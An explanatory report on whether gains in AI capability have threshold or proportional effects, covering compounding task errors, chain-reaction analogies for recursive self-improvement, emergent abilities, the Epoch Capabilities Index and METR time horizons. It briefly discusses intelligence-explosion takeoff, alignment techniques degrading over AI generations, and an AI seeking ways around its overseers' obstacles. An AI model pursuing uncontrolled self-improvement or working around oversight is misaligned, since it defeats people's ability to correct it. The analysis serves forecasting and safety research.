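# Do Gains in AI Capability Have Threshold or Proportional Effects? Everyday Tasks, Contests and Recursive Self-Improvement

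## What is the difference between a threshold effect and a proportional one?

A new AI model usually scores somewhat higher than its predecessor on tests of programming, mathematics or research skill, and the people who build, buy or regulate such systems have to judge what the higher score will mean in practice. Some researchers expect slightly better systems to bring slightly better results, while others expect small gains to carry AI past certain points after which the results change disproportionately. The disagreement matters most for AI research itself, because AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors, and a small gain there could either fade or compound.

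Suppose one AI system is 1 per cent better than another on some test. If both spend a day answering customers' letters, the better one may well write about 1 per cent more letters that are satisfactory. If both must write a program with 100 parts that fails when any part is wrong, the better one may succeed more than twice as often. If each system helps to design the next, a 1 per cent difference that recurs in every round can determine whether the process dies away or grows.

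### Capability, outcome and elasticity

Capability means what a system can do, as measured by a stated test or index. Outcome means what results from using the system, such as finished work, money earned, a contest won or progress in research. The two need separate names because either can change without the other.

Economists use elasticity to describe the link between capability and an outcome. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the percentage change in an output that a 1 per cent change in an input causes when the other inputs stay the same. If the outcome equals capability raised to the power *a*, the elasticity is *a* at every level of capability.

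A proportional effect has an elasticity of about 1, so 1 per cent more capability raises the outcome by about 1 per cent. Proportional effects belong to a wider class, smooth advantages, in which the outcome rises steadily with capability, whether or not in proportion, and there is no level of capability at which something new begins. With an elasticity of 0.5, doubling capability raises the outcome by 41 per cent. With an elasticity of 2, doubling capability quadruples it. This last case is still a smooth advantage, though it is easy to mistake for a threshold because the outcome grows much faster than capability.

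A threshold effect needs such a point. A small change in capability produces a large change in outcome because the system has passed it. (All these percentages presuppose a scale on which "1 per cent better" means something, which many AI tests do not provide.)

### Three meanings of "threshold"

Writers on AI use "threshold" to mean at least three different things, and much of the argument about thresholds comes from confusing them.

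One kind of threshold effect is a true step in the outcome. A five-metre ladder does not reach a ledge at 5.04 metres, but a ladder 1 per cent longer does. Extra length makes no difference unless it takes the ladder past that height. Steps like this tend to disappear when many outcomes are added together. With a thousand ledges at different heights, the number within reach rises gradually with the length of the ladder, even though each ledge is all or nothing. So a system can show thresholds on each task and a smooth advantage over all its work.

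Another is a steep but continuous S-curve. The outcome stays near zero over a long range of capability, climbs quickly through a narrow band, and then flattens near its maximum. Whether anyone notices the intermediate values depends on how wide the band is compared with the usual gap in capability between one model and the next. If a single release crosses the whole band, users see failure turn suddenly into success, even though the curve is continuous.

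The remaining sense of "threshold" concerns the growth of a quantity that feeds back on itself. The threshold separates two paths the quantity can take, such as dying out and growing. The outcome need not change dramatically at the moment of crossing.

A step or a steep S-curve is therefore different from a threshold in growth, and neither implies the other. A new model might suddenly be able to finish a valuable kind of task but contribute nothing to designing its successor. AI progress might also start to speed up further progress in a month when no product looks much different.

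### Tasks in which every step must go right

Steep S-curves arise from simple arithmetic. Suppose a task has *n* independent steps, the system gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake makes the whole task fail. The chance of success is then *p*ⁿ.

A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has about a 37 per cent chance of finishing a 100-step task. A system that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time has about a 90 per cent chance. The second system is less than 1 per cent more accurate per step, but it completes about two and a half times as many tasks.

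The elasticity of *p*ⁿ with respect to *p* is *n*, so in a task of 100 steps, a very small percentage gain in accuracy per step raises the completion rate by about a hundred times that percentage. The S-shape appears as the error rate falls by equal factors. A system that errs on 10 per cent of its steps finishes the 100-step task about once in 38,000 attempts. It finishes 37 per cent of the time at an error rate of 1 per cent, 90 per cent at 0.1 per cent, and 99 per cent at 0.01 per cent. Nearly all the improvement comes as the error rate falls from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Earlier reductions barely change the completion rate, and later ones can add less than 10 percentage points.

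Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, used the same formula in his newsletter *Import AI* to illustrate how errors compound when AI systems build other AI systems. If a technique for keeping AI systems to their makers' intentions is 99.9 per cent accurate in each generation, and each generation trains the next, its accuracy falls to about 95 per cent after 50 generations and to little more than 60 per cent after 500. Both the formula and Clark's illustration assume that errors are never repaired. If a system or a person detects and corrects mistakes, one error no longer ruins everything, and the curve becomes much gentler.

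### Chain reactions

A threshold in growth requires feedback, and the simplest model of feedback is a chain reaction. In a nuclear reactor, a neutron splits a uranium atom, the split atom releases more neutrons, and some of these split further atoms. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of units (here, neutrons) that each unit produces in the next round. A reaction that starts with one unit has *k* units after one round, *k*² after two and *k*ⁿ after *n*.

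| Multiplication factor *k* | Units after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds | Total over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | practically 0 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no limit |
| 1.01 | 1.10 | 2.7 | about 21,000 | no limit |

A reaction that multiplies by 0.99 each round and one that multiplies by 1.01 are hard to tell apart after 10 rounds. After 1,000 rounds, the first has almost died out and the second has grown about 21,000-fold. Someone who watched only the early rounds would have little reason to expect this divergence.

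In a contest over a fixed number of rounds, raising *k* by 0.01 matters roughly as much below 1 as it does when it takes *k* past 1. Moving from 0.98 to 0.99, for example, multiplies the number of units after 1,000 rounds by about 26,000, yet 0.99 is not a threshold, because both reactions die out. The last two rows therefore don't prove that anything abrupt happens at *k* = 1. The value 1 is special because the process needs a continual supply of new units from outside only when *k* is below it.

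The column of totals matters just as much for AI. Adding up the units in every round gives 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ and so on, which equals 1/(1 − *k*) for any *k* below 1. The total is 2 at *k* = 0.5, 10 at *k* = 0.9 and 100 at *k* = 0.99. Its elasticity with respect to *k* is *k*/(1 − *k*), which is 1 at *k* = 0.5, 9 at *k* = 0.9 and 99 at *k* = 0.99. So the same formula gives a proportional effect at *k* = 0.5 and a highly disproportionate one at *k* = 0.99, even though both values are below the threshold.

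Suppose that each improvement to an AI system allows the system to find, on average, 0.9 of a further improvement. Each improvement that humans contribute then leads to ten in total, including the original. Progress would be much faster than with humans working alone, but it would still stop soon after the humans did. A large speed-up from AI is therefore not, by itself, evidence that research has become self-sustaining.

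The formulas *p*ⁿ and *k*ⁿ both describe repeated multiplication, so the 0.37 in the table is the same figure as the 37 per cent for the 100-step task. The difference is that *p*, a probability, cannot exceed 1, while *k*, a multiplication factor, has no upper limit. The benefit of greater reliability therefore levels off as success approaches certainty.

### From Turing's atomic pile to the present analogy

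Alan Turing (1950) compared minds to nuclear reactors before artificial intelligence was a field. In the paper that introduced his "imitation game", he was answering an objection he traced to Ada Lovelace, who wrote about Charles Babbage's computing engine in the nineteenth century. She had objected that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. Turing replied that an idea put into a machine might be like a neutron entering a reactor. The disturbance dies away if the reactor is below the critical size, but in a larger one it may keep growing until it destroys the reactor. He suggested that most human minds are "subcritical" and give back on average less than one idea for each idea they receive, while a few respond with a whole theory. He then asked, "Can a machine be made to be supercritical?" He offered no proof, and described this passage and the next as "recitations tending to produce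 belief".

Turing described ideas multiplying inside a single mind. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, introduced the idea that machines might multiply their own ability. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

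Good's argument joins two different thresholds. The machine first reaches the capability of the best human designers, and from this he infers a change in how growth behaves. The inference needs a further premise about how much better each machine's designs are than the machine itself. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham 2026), a survey of terms, quotes the philosopher David Chalmers's 2010 version of that premise, the "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The classic case for an explosion therefore assumes a proportional effect at each step, and the explosion comes from repeating the step. Cunningham and colleagues reject Good's "unquestionably" because a machine that designs better machines need not set off an explosion if new ideas become harder to find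 or a scarce input holds up the loop.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated the nuclear comparison with figures from the first artificial chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942. The team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of the pile in stages. Each pull raised *k*, and the neutron count climbed and then levelled off, as the formula 1/(1 − *k*) predicts for a pile that receives a constant trickle of stray neutrons. A final pull of twelve inches raised *k* to 1.0006, and the count doubled every two minutes instead of levelling off. When the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later, the count had doubled about fourteen times and was some 16,000 times higher.

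Fermi had time to watch this happen because about 0.6 per cent of fission neutrons emerge late, from the decay of the fragments. Without them the pile's *k* would have been only 0.9946, so these delayed neutrons limited how fast the reaction could grow. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to bring *k* to 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The value of *k* determines whether a reaction grows, but its speed also depends on how long each round takes. For AI, the corresponding quantity is the generation time, the interval between an improvement and the point when a better successor is doing research itself.

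Yudkowsky warned that he was not arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent. He used *k* to sort opinions about the returns from using intelligence to improve intelligence. Someone who thinks that each further gain takes exponentially more computing power expects a "fizzle", with *k* below 1. Someone who expects AI to behave like the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades, puts *k* slightly above 1. Someone who stresses that an AI, unlike a human, could enlarge and redesign its own mind may put *k* far above 1. He also noted that an intelligent agent looks for ways around an obstacle, whereas uranium bricks do not push the control rod back out. On the other hand, *k* stays constant in a simple chain reaction but may fall in research, where the easiest discoveries tend to come first.

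Yudkowsky and Nate Soares still use the analogy in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They answer the title's question with "Probably". They write that adding a little more uranium moves the multiplication factor smoothly from just below 1 to just above it. No new kind of neutron appears, but a reaction that would have died out now runs away. Steady progress on a chart of AI abilities therefore does not guarantee that the consequences will be steady too.

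This is a sound reply to the claim that smooth inputs must have smooth effects, since one counterexample is enough. It does not show that AI development has a multiplication factor near 1, and Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody knows where the thresholds are. They use "threshold effect" for both the runaway reaction and the gap in ability between humans and chimpanzees, which appears to be a jump in results. Their wider case does not depend on either, because they think AI will become dangerous whether it improves quickly or slowly. Thresholds mainly affect how much warning people will get.

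The analogy is also inexact on both sides of the threshold. A chain reaction with a constant *k* above 1 grows exponentially, by the same percentage in every round, and one with *k* below 1 dies out. In economists' growth models of AI, the threshold usually separates progress whose percentage rate falls from progress whose percentage rate keeps rising, so there can still be a great deal of progress below it.

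### What people mean by "recursive self-improvement"

The feedback that Good described is now usually called recursive self-improvement, or RSI, a term that Yudkowsky popularised and perhaps coined in 2001. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises his usage as a system improving its capacity to improve, not merely getting better at its tasks. The term has since taken on several other meanings. In the broadest sense, any feedback from AI capabilities to AI improvement is enough. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, lists the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and the entrepreneur Elon Musk among those who use the term this way. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* likewise covers everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing most of it.

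Other writers set a higher bar for recursive self-improvement. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, requires a closed loop in which each round brings bigger gains than the last and friction does not wear the process down. In *Lossy self-improvement* he predicts that friction will wear it down, so that AI becomes central to its own development without a runaway. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Clark published in June 2026, reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and they add that "we are not there yet". In his newsletter, Clark calls this the "maximalist" version and also describes a "prosaic" one, a compounding rise in the productivity of AI companies, which he thinks has already begun at Anthropic. His answer to whether recursive self-improvement has started therefore depends on which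 version is meant.

The technical survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) draws the line elsewhere, reserving the term RSI for open-ended processes in which a system also alters the standard it is measured against or the mechanism by which it improves. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers it covers concern "bounded self-refinement", in which a system gets better against a fixed outside standard, such as a set of software tests. The survey also distinguishes loops in which a person reviews every change, loops in which a person audits results that an automatic signal has already scored, and loops with no human review.

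These definitions differ in at least two ways: how much of the work AI does, and how strongly each improvement promotes the next. In the broad sense, recursive self-improvement is the feedback in which AI systems help to produce more capable AI systems, which has the advantage of assuming nothing about either. Cunningham and colleagues call the strong case self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even though human labour and computing power do not grow. They distinguish this from the ability of AI to do research as well and as cheaply as humans, and from an intelligence explosion, which they define strictly as capabilities reaching infinity in finite time. A company could automate all its research and still see progress slow down if each discovery made the next one sufficiently harder. Progress could also accelerate while a constant number of human researchers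 kept working.

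## How far does the answer depend on how capability is measured?

A proportional effect is defined in percentages, but most tests of AI support only an ordinal scale, which ranks systems without fixing the distances between them. If model A answers more questions correctly than model B, A is probably better at that kind of question, but the ranking doesn't show by how much. A cardinal scale gives the distances a meaning too, but some cardinal scales don't support ratios. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as the step from 20 to 30, yet 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, since the ratio changes when both are converted to Fahrenheit (68 and 50). Percentages, and therefore elasticities, also need a true zero, which length, money and working time have.

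A test score seems to have a natural zero, since a model can get no answers right, but the same improvement can still be measured in several ways. A model that improves from 98 to 99 per cent on an exam gives about 1 per cent more right answers, makes half as many mistakes, and roughly doubles its ratio of right answers to wrong ones, from 49 to 99. If the sales of the firm using the model rise by 10 per cent as a result, the elasticity of sales is about 10 when capability means the number of right answers, and about 0.1 when it means the ratio of right to wrong.

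Changing the capability scale does not change a ranking. It also does not remove a true step, because stretching the capability axis cannot close a gap in the outcome. But a steep S-curve can become a straight line if the new units spread out the narrow range of capability where the outcome climbs.

### One history of chess, three curves

Chess has an unusually good measure of skill, the Elo rating, but even there the shape of progress depends on the scale. Ignoring draws, a lead of *d* Elo points gives odds of winning of 10^(*d*/400) to 1. A lead of 100 points gives odds of about 1.8 to 1, a lead of 400 gives 10 to 1, and every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. If a program gains 50 points a year while its opponent stays the same, its progress is linear in rating but exponential in odds, which grow by about a third each year.

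| Year | Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning a game | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

Progress is linear in Elo points and exponential in odds, but it levels off in games won. Which column matters depends on what someone wants from the program. A player who wants to win most games gets nearly all the benefit by year 8, while one who needs 100 wins in a row gets nearly all of it after year 8. A streak that long, like a 100-step task, requires a very high success rate at each step.

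In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses chess to show that whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the measure. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a quantity called strength, and a player's odds against an opponent equal the ratio of their strengths. Papers that describe chess programs as improving "only linearly" are therefore reporting the logarithm of strength, and could equally well have reported exponential progress in strength itself.

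Ord argues that even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems by intelligence, they would still have no agreed way to assign numbers to the ranking. The same history can therefore show increasing returns on one scale and diminishing returns on another. In his example, a score that grows as the tenth power of time rises by 1,023 between year 1 and year 2 and by 58,025 between year 2 and year 3, which looks like rapid acceleration. The natural logarithm of that score, 10 log *t*, describes the same progress but rises by 6.9 and then by 4.1, which looks like a slowdown.

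The same difficulty affects claims about feedback. If capability grows at a rate proportional to its own level, better systems improve faster on that scale, but the logarithm of capability grows at a constant rate. Even a curve that rises to infinity may be harmless. Ord considers a system that makes fewer and fewer mistakes at one kind of task until it makes none. Its average time between failures becomes infinite, while its success rate reaches 100 per cent. Ord also identifies some features of explosive growth that hold on a wide range of scales, and these matter for the theory of self-improvement.

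### How scoring can produce a sudden ability

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) started the best-known dispute about thresholds in AI capability. It defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On some tasks, models scored no better than chance until they reached a certain size, when scores rose sharply. This looked like a threshold in capability itself and raised the worry that a slightly larger model might acquire a dangerous skill without warning.

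Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring creates most of the jumps. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words, parts of words or digits. Suppose its accuracy per token improves smoothly as models grow, and the test gives credit only when the whole answer is right. If errors are independent, the score is the per-token accuracy raised to the power of the answer's length, the same formula that governs a task with many steps. For a ten-token answer it gives these figures:

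| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily down the table, while the share of perfect answers barely rises at first and then rises steeply. A small test exaggerates the contrast. On 100 questions, a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.60 has a 55 per cent chance of getting no answer entirely right, in which case the researchers would record that it cannot do the task.

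Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation on four models of the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). When only a perfect answer counted, the ability to multiply two-digit numbers or add four-digit ones seemed to emerge abruptly. When they rescored the same answers by the number of tokens that needed correcting, the improvement became gradual. They then added more test questions and found that even the smallest models scored above chance.

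They also examined the claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. More than 92 per cent of these claims came from just two of the 39 scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only when the model gives its highest probability to the correct option in a multiple-choice question. For LaMDA, a family of Google models, the jumps vanished when the researchers used the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing an all-or-nothing measure.

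This can happen even with short answers. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a hidden score rises smoothly with scale but the test records only whether it exceeds a pass mark. Averaging easy and hard questions together can also create an apparent threshold that does not appear when each group is scored separately.

Rescoring does not change what a user receives, however. A bank transfer with nine correct digits in a ten-digit account number still fails, so the all-or-nothing score is the right one for the customer. Schaeffer and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that a smooth rise in capability, measured by per-token accuracy, can produce a steep S-curve in outcomes, measured by usable answers. Their explanation also lets researchers estimate where the steep part will begin by measuring per-token accuracy in small models.

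### Jumps that survive a change of scoring

Other researchers have found transitions that smoother scoring does not remove. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They compared the models by pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. Models with the same loss had similar test scores, whatever their size.

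On eight of the twelve tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. These four were MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K (school mathematics problems). For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues then replaced accuracy with two other measures, the probability the model gave to the correct option and the Brier score. With both, the marked improvement still began at about the same loss. The Brier score also fell somewhat before that point, but Du and colleagues caution that a lower Brier score does not always mean better answers.

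This is a serious objection to the idea that scoring explains everything. But scores rise gradually once loss falls below 2.2, and a small fall in loss near that point produces only a small gain in score, so this is not a threshold effect in the strict sense. Simple extrapolation from the models with higher losses would still have missed the rise, because their scores form a flat line.

*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a clearer example of a true step. Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, process their input in a series of layers. The paper describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can solve only if it has a minimum number of layers, which depends on the problem's difficulty. Awarding partial credit would not make the ability to solve it improve gradually as layers are added. The problem is artificial,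 however, so the result shows that such steps can exist, but not how often they occur in ordinary tasks.

Averages can also conceal jumps. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), training runs that differ only in their random starting point may split into two groups, one with the ability and one without, while the average over all runs rises gradually. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time. None of these measures has a pass mark, so a pass mark cannot have caused the changes.

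By November 2026 the dispute had narrowed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps in capability but not all. Researchers have seen sharp transitions in continuous measures, in the loss on individual examples, and in a model's internal representations during a single training run. It is still unclear which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in the model's internal mechanisms. The distinction between a sharp change within one training run and a jump between successive released models also matters for forecasting, because released models may differ in size, data and training method all at once.

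### Predicting task scores from scale

If most abilities developed smoothly, researchers should be able to forecast a large model's test scores from those of smaller ones. Attempts in 2025 and 2026 have had mixed results. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data on how task performance relates to pre-training loss. A straight line closely fitted the suitably transformed scores in only 39 per cent of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setting could alter the trend completely.

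Later that year, by contrast, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reported that, with a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows a simple power law in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. This is close to the form that Schaeffer and colleagues' model implies, because taking the logarithm of *p*ⁿ turns a steep curve back into a smooth one.

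Suppose, as an invented example of such a law, that each tenfold increase in compute halves the logarithm of accuracy, which is the same as taking the square root of accuracy. A model that starts at 0.1 per cent then scores 3 per cent after one tenfold increase, 18 per cent after two, 42 per cent after three, 65 per cent after four and 81 per cent after five. Most users would see the gains in the middle of this sequence as a breakthrough, even though the law has no threshold.

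The two results conflict less than they seem to. Lourie and colleagues compared many experimental settings and started from the loss, whereas the power law starts from compute and holds the training recipe fixed. Prediction appears to work well within one recipe but poorly across recipes. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) accurately forecasts the performance of versions of Meta's Llama 2 models by adding a second variable, the amount of text in the prompt.

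Some tasks improve steadily with scale, others level off and a few get worse. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) therefore trains a neural network to predict each task's future performance from its history, instead of using a single formula. On 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped curves. Both errors are small, which suggests that large surprises are uncommon on tests like these. But an average over 66 tasks could hide an abrupt change in one of them, and if that task measured a dangerous skill, the change might matter more than the average.

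Even a flat stretch in scores followed by a rise can have more than one cause. Denain's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* plots results on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Most models trained with fewer than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations did no better than guessing. Above that level, scores rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. Some of the weaker models did worse than chance because they misunderstood the format of the questions. The change in slope therefore partly reflects the test, which cannot measure a model's knowledge if the model fails to follow the instructions.

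### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single test can also compare models only within a limited range, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones near 100 per cent. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which researchers often use to describe the overall pace of AI progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

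The index assigns each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

This is an S-curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent, and the slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best reproduce all the known scores. Because different models are tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, two models can be placed on the same scale even if they have no benchmark in common.

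The formula does not fix the zero or the size of the unit, so both must be chosen. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, a difference of 15 per cent. On the original paper's scale, they scored 1.81 and 2.65, a difference of 46 per cent. Neither percentage is informative, because both depend on the choice of zero, and Epoch AI warns that absolute values are meaningless. The scale is meant to be read by differences, so a gain of 10 points should be equally impressive anywhere on it.

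Even that depends on the chosen S-curve. The formula implies that each extra point multiplies the ratio of marks gained to marks lost by a fixed factor, much as each Elo point multiplies the odds of winning. The exponential of the index would rank every model in the same order and fit the scores just as well, once the formula is rewritten to match. On that scale, linear growth in ECI becomes exponential growth.

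Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists WeirdML and ARC-AGI with the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21, so the same gain in capability changes their scores by different amounts.

| ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 35 more capability points to go from 20 to 80 per cent on WeirdML, and about 13 to do the same on ARC-AGI. Those gains would barely raise its score on a much easier benchmark it has already mastered.

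The best models' ECI has risen in nearly straight lines. Epoch AI puts the rate at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The rate for models without this feature was 6 points a year. Ho and colleagues found that the pace rose similarly in spring 2024, by a factor of 1.95.

A sudden change of pace is harder to dismiss as an artefact of the scale than a gradual one. Any smooth rescaling multiplies the speeds just before and just after the break by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. The choice of benchmarks could still exaggerate the change, since Ho and colleagues say their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Their method also detected an acceleration in 38 per cent of simulated histories that contained none.

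Ho and colleagues also found that capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. The method does not assume this, because the fit uses no information about compute or release dates. The slope is uncertain, because they estimated it from three families of Llama models with four models in each, and got 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12. At their average of 0.168, ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units on the original scale, a little under half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

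At the average slope of this line, each further unit on the original scale multiplies the compute required by about 380. That does not prove diminishing returns, because the line relates compute to the index, and an outcome can respond to the index in any number of ways. Benchmark scores follow S-curves, some steep and some shallow. Time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, rises exponentially with the index in Ho and colleagues' data. Combining that fit with the average slope suggests that ten times the compute multiplies the time horizon by about four, an elasticity of roughly 0.6. The relation therefore looks logarithmic in ECI points but is a power law in task length, which still grows less than proportionally with compute.

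Time horizons have the advantage of a unit that exists outside the tests. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that combining many benchmarks in the ECI means giving up such a unit, which makes the index harder to interpret. Neither measure records money earned or research completed. A straight line between compute and ECI is equally compatible with an outcome that rises smoothly and one that jumps, so researchers would have to measure earnings and research output directly against the index to find out whether either rises in proportion to capability.

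## Why do small gains in reliability matter so much on long tasks?

The formula *p*ⁿ, the chance of getting *n* steps right at an accuracy of *p* per step, also gives the length of task that a system can finish half the time. If *p*ⁿ = ½, taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln *p* = −ln 2, and therefore

*n* = ln 2 / (−ln *p*).

At *p* = 0.99 this is 0.693/0.01005, or about 69 steps. At *p* = 0.999 it is about 693.

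| Accuracy per step | Errors | Steps at a 50% chance of success | Chance of finishing 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 7 | practically 0 |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 69 | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 61% |
| 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 | 6,931 | 95% |

For someone who needs 500-step tasks done, a gain of 0.9 percentage points in per-step accuracy looks like a threshold effect, because the system goes from almost always failing to usually succeeding. The same gain cuts the error rate to a tenth and makes the feasible task ten times longer. The feasible length, meaning the length of task completed half the time, is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, because −ln *p* is almost equal to the error rate when errors are rare. If capability means the average number of steps between errors and the outcome is the feasible length, the elasticity is about 1 and the effect is proportional.

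The formula also shows how progress can slow on short tests while staying steady on long tasks. To keep doubling the feasible length, a system that starts at 99 per cent accuracy must reach about 99.5 per cent, then 99.75, then 99.875, with each gain half the size of the one before. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) make this argument and test how closely real language models follow the formula.

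### A long task with nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no outside knowledge or planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn the model receives one or more of the words, looks up their values and adds them to a running total.

The first experiment tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters. They received one word per turn and had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. Larger models went much longer without a mistake, but even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50 per cent within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

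The models fell short because their accuracy per turn declined as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the models' earlier answers. With a fully correct record, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm. The more wrong answers the record contained, the further accuracy fell. Length had almost no effect on models with more than 200 billion parameters, but they still made more mistakes when the record contained mistakes. Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not make more mistakes, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

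A last experiment measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors are independent, these results imply that GPT-5 was 99.99 per cent accurate per step and Gemini 2.5 Pro 99.81 per cent. Almost nobody would notice that gap on an ordinary test, yet GPT-5 handled 18 times as many steps. Sinha and colleagues caution that success on this task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, because real tasks offer many possible actions and often more than one correct plan.

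### How METR measures a time horizon

Real work does not divide neatly into steps, so METR measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person needs to do it. It introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) with 170 tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a program can score.
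2. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the rest it relies on estimates.
3. An AI system attempts each task, usually six times.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

The fitted curve has the form

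chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *t* is the human time, *h* the 50 per cent time horizon and *β* the steepness of the decline. A horizon of two hours therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks. It does not mean that the system works for two hours, and AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. The time horizon of the best models doubled about every 196 days over 2019–2025, though this figure relies on the older suite for the earliest models. Since 2023 it has doubled every 131 days, with a 95 per cent interval of 107 to 161 days. The first rate multiplies the horizon by 3.6 a year and the second by 6.9. Part of the difference comes from the choice of tasks, because the older suite gave a doubling time of 165 days for the period since 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability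 in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the trend to estimate the automation of AI research.

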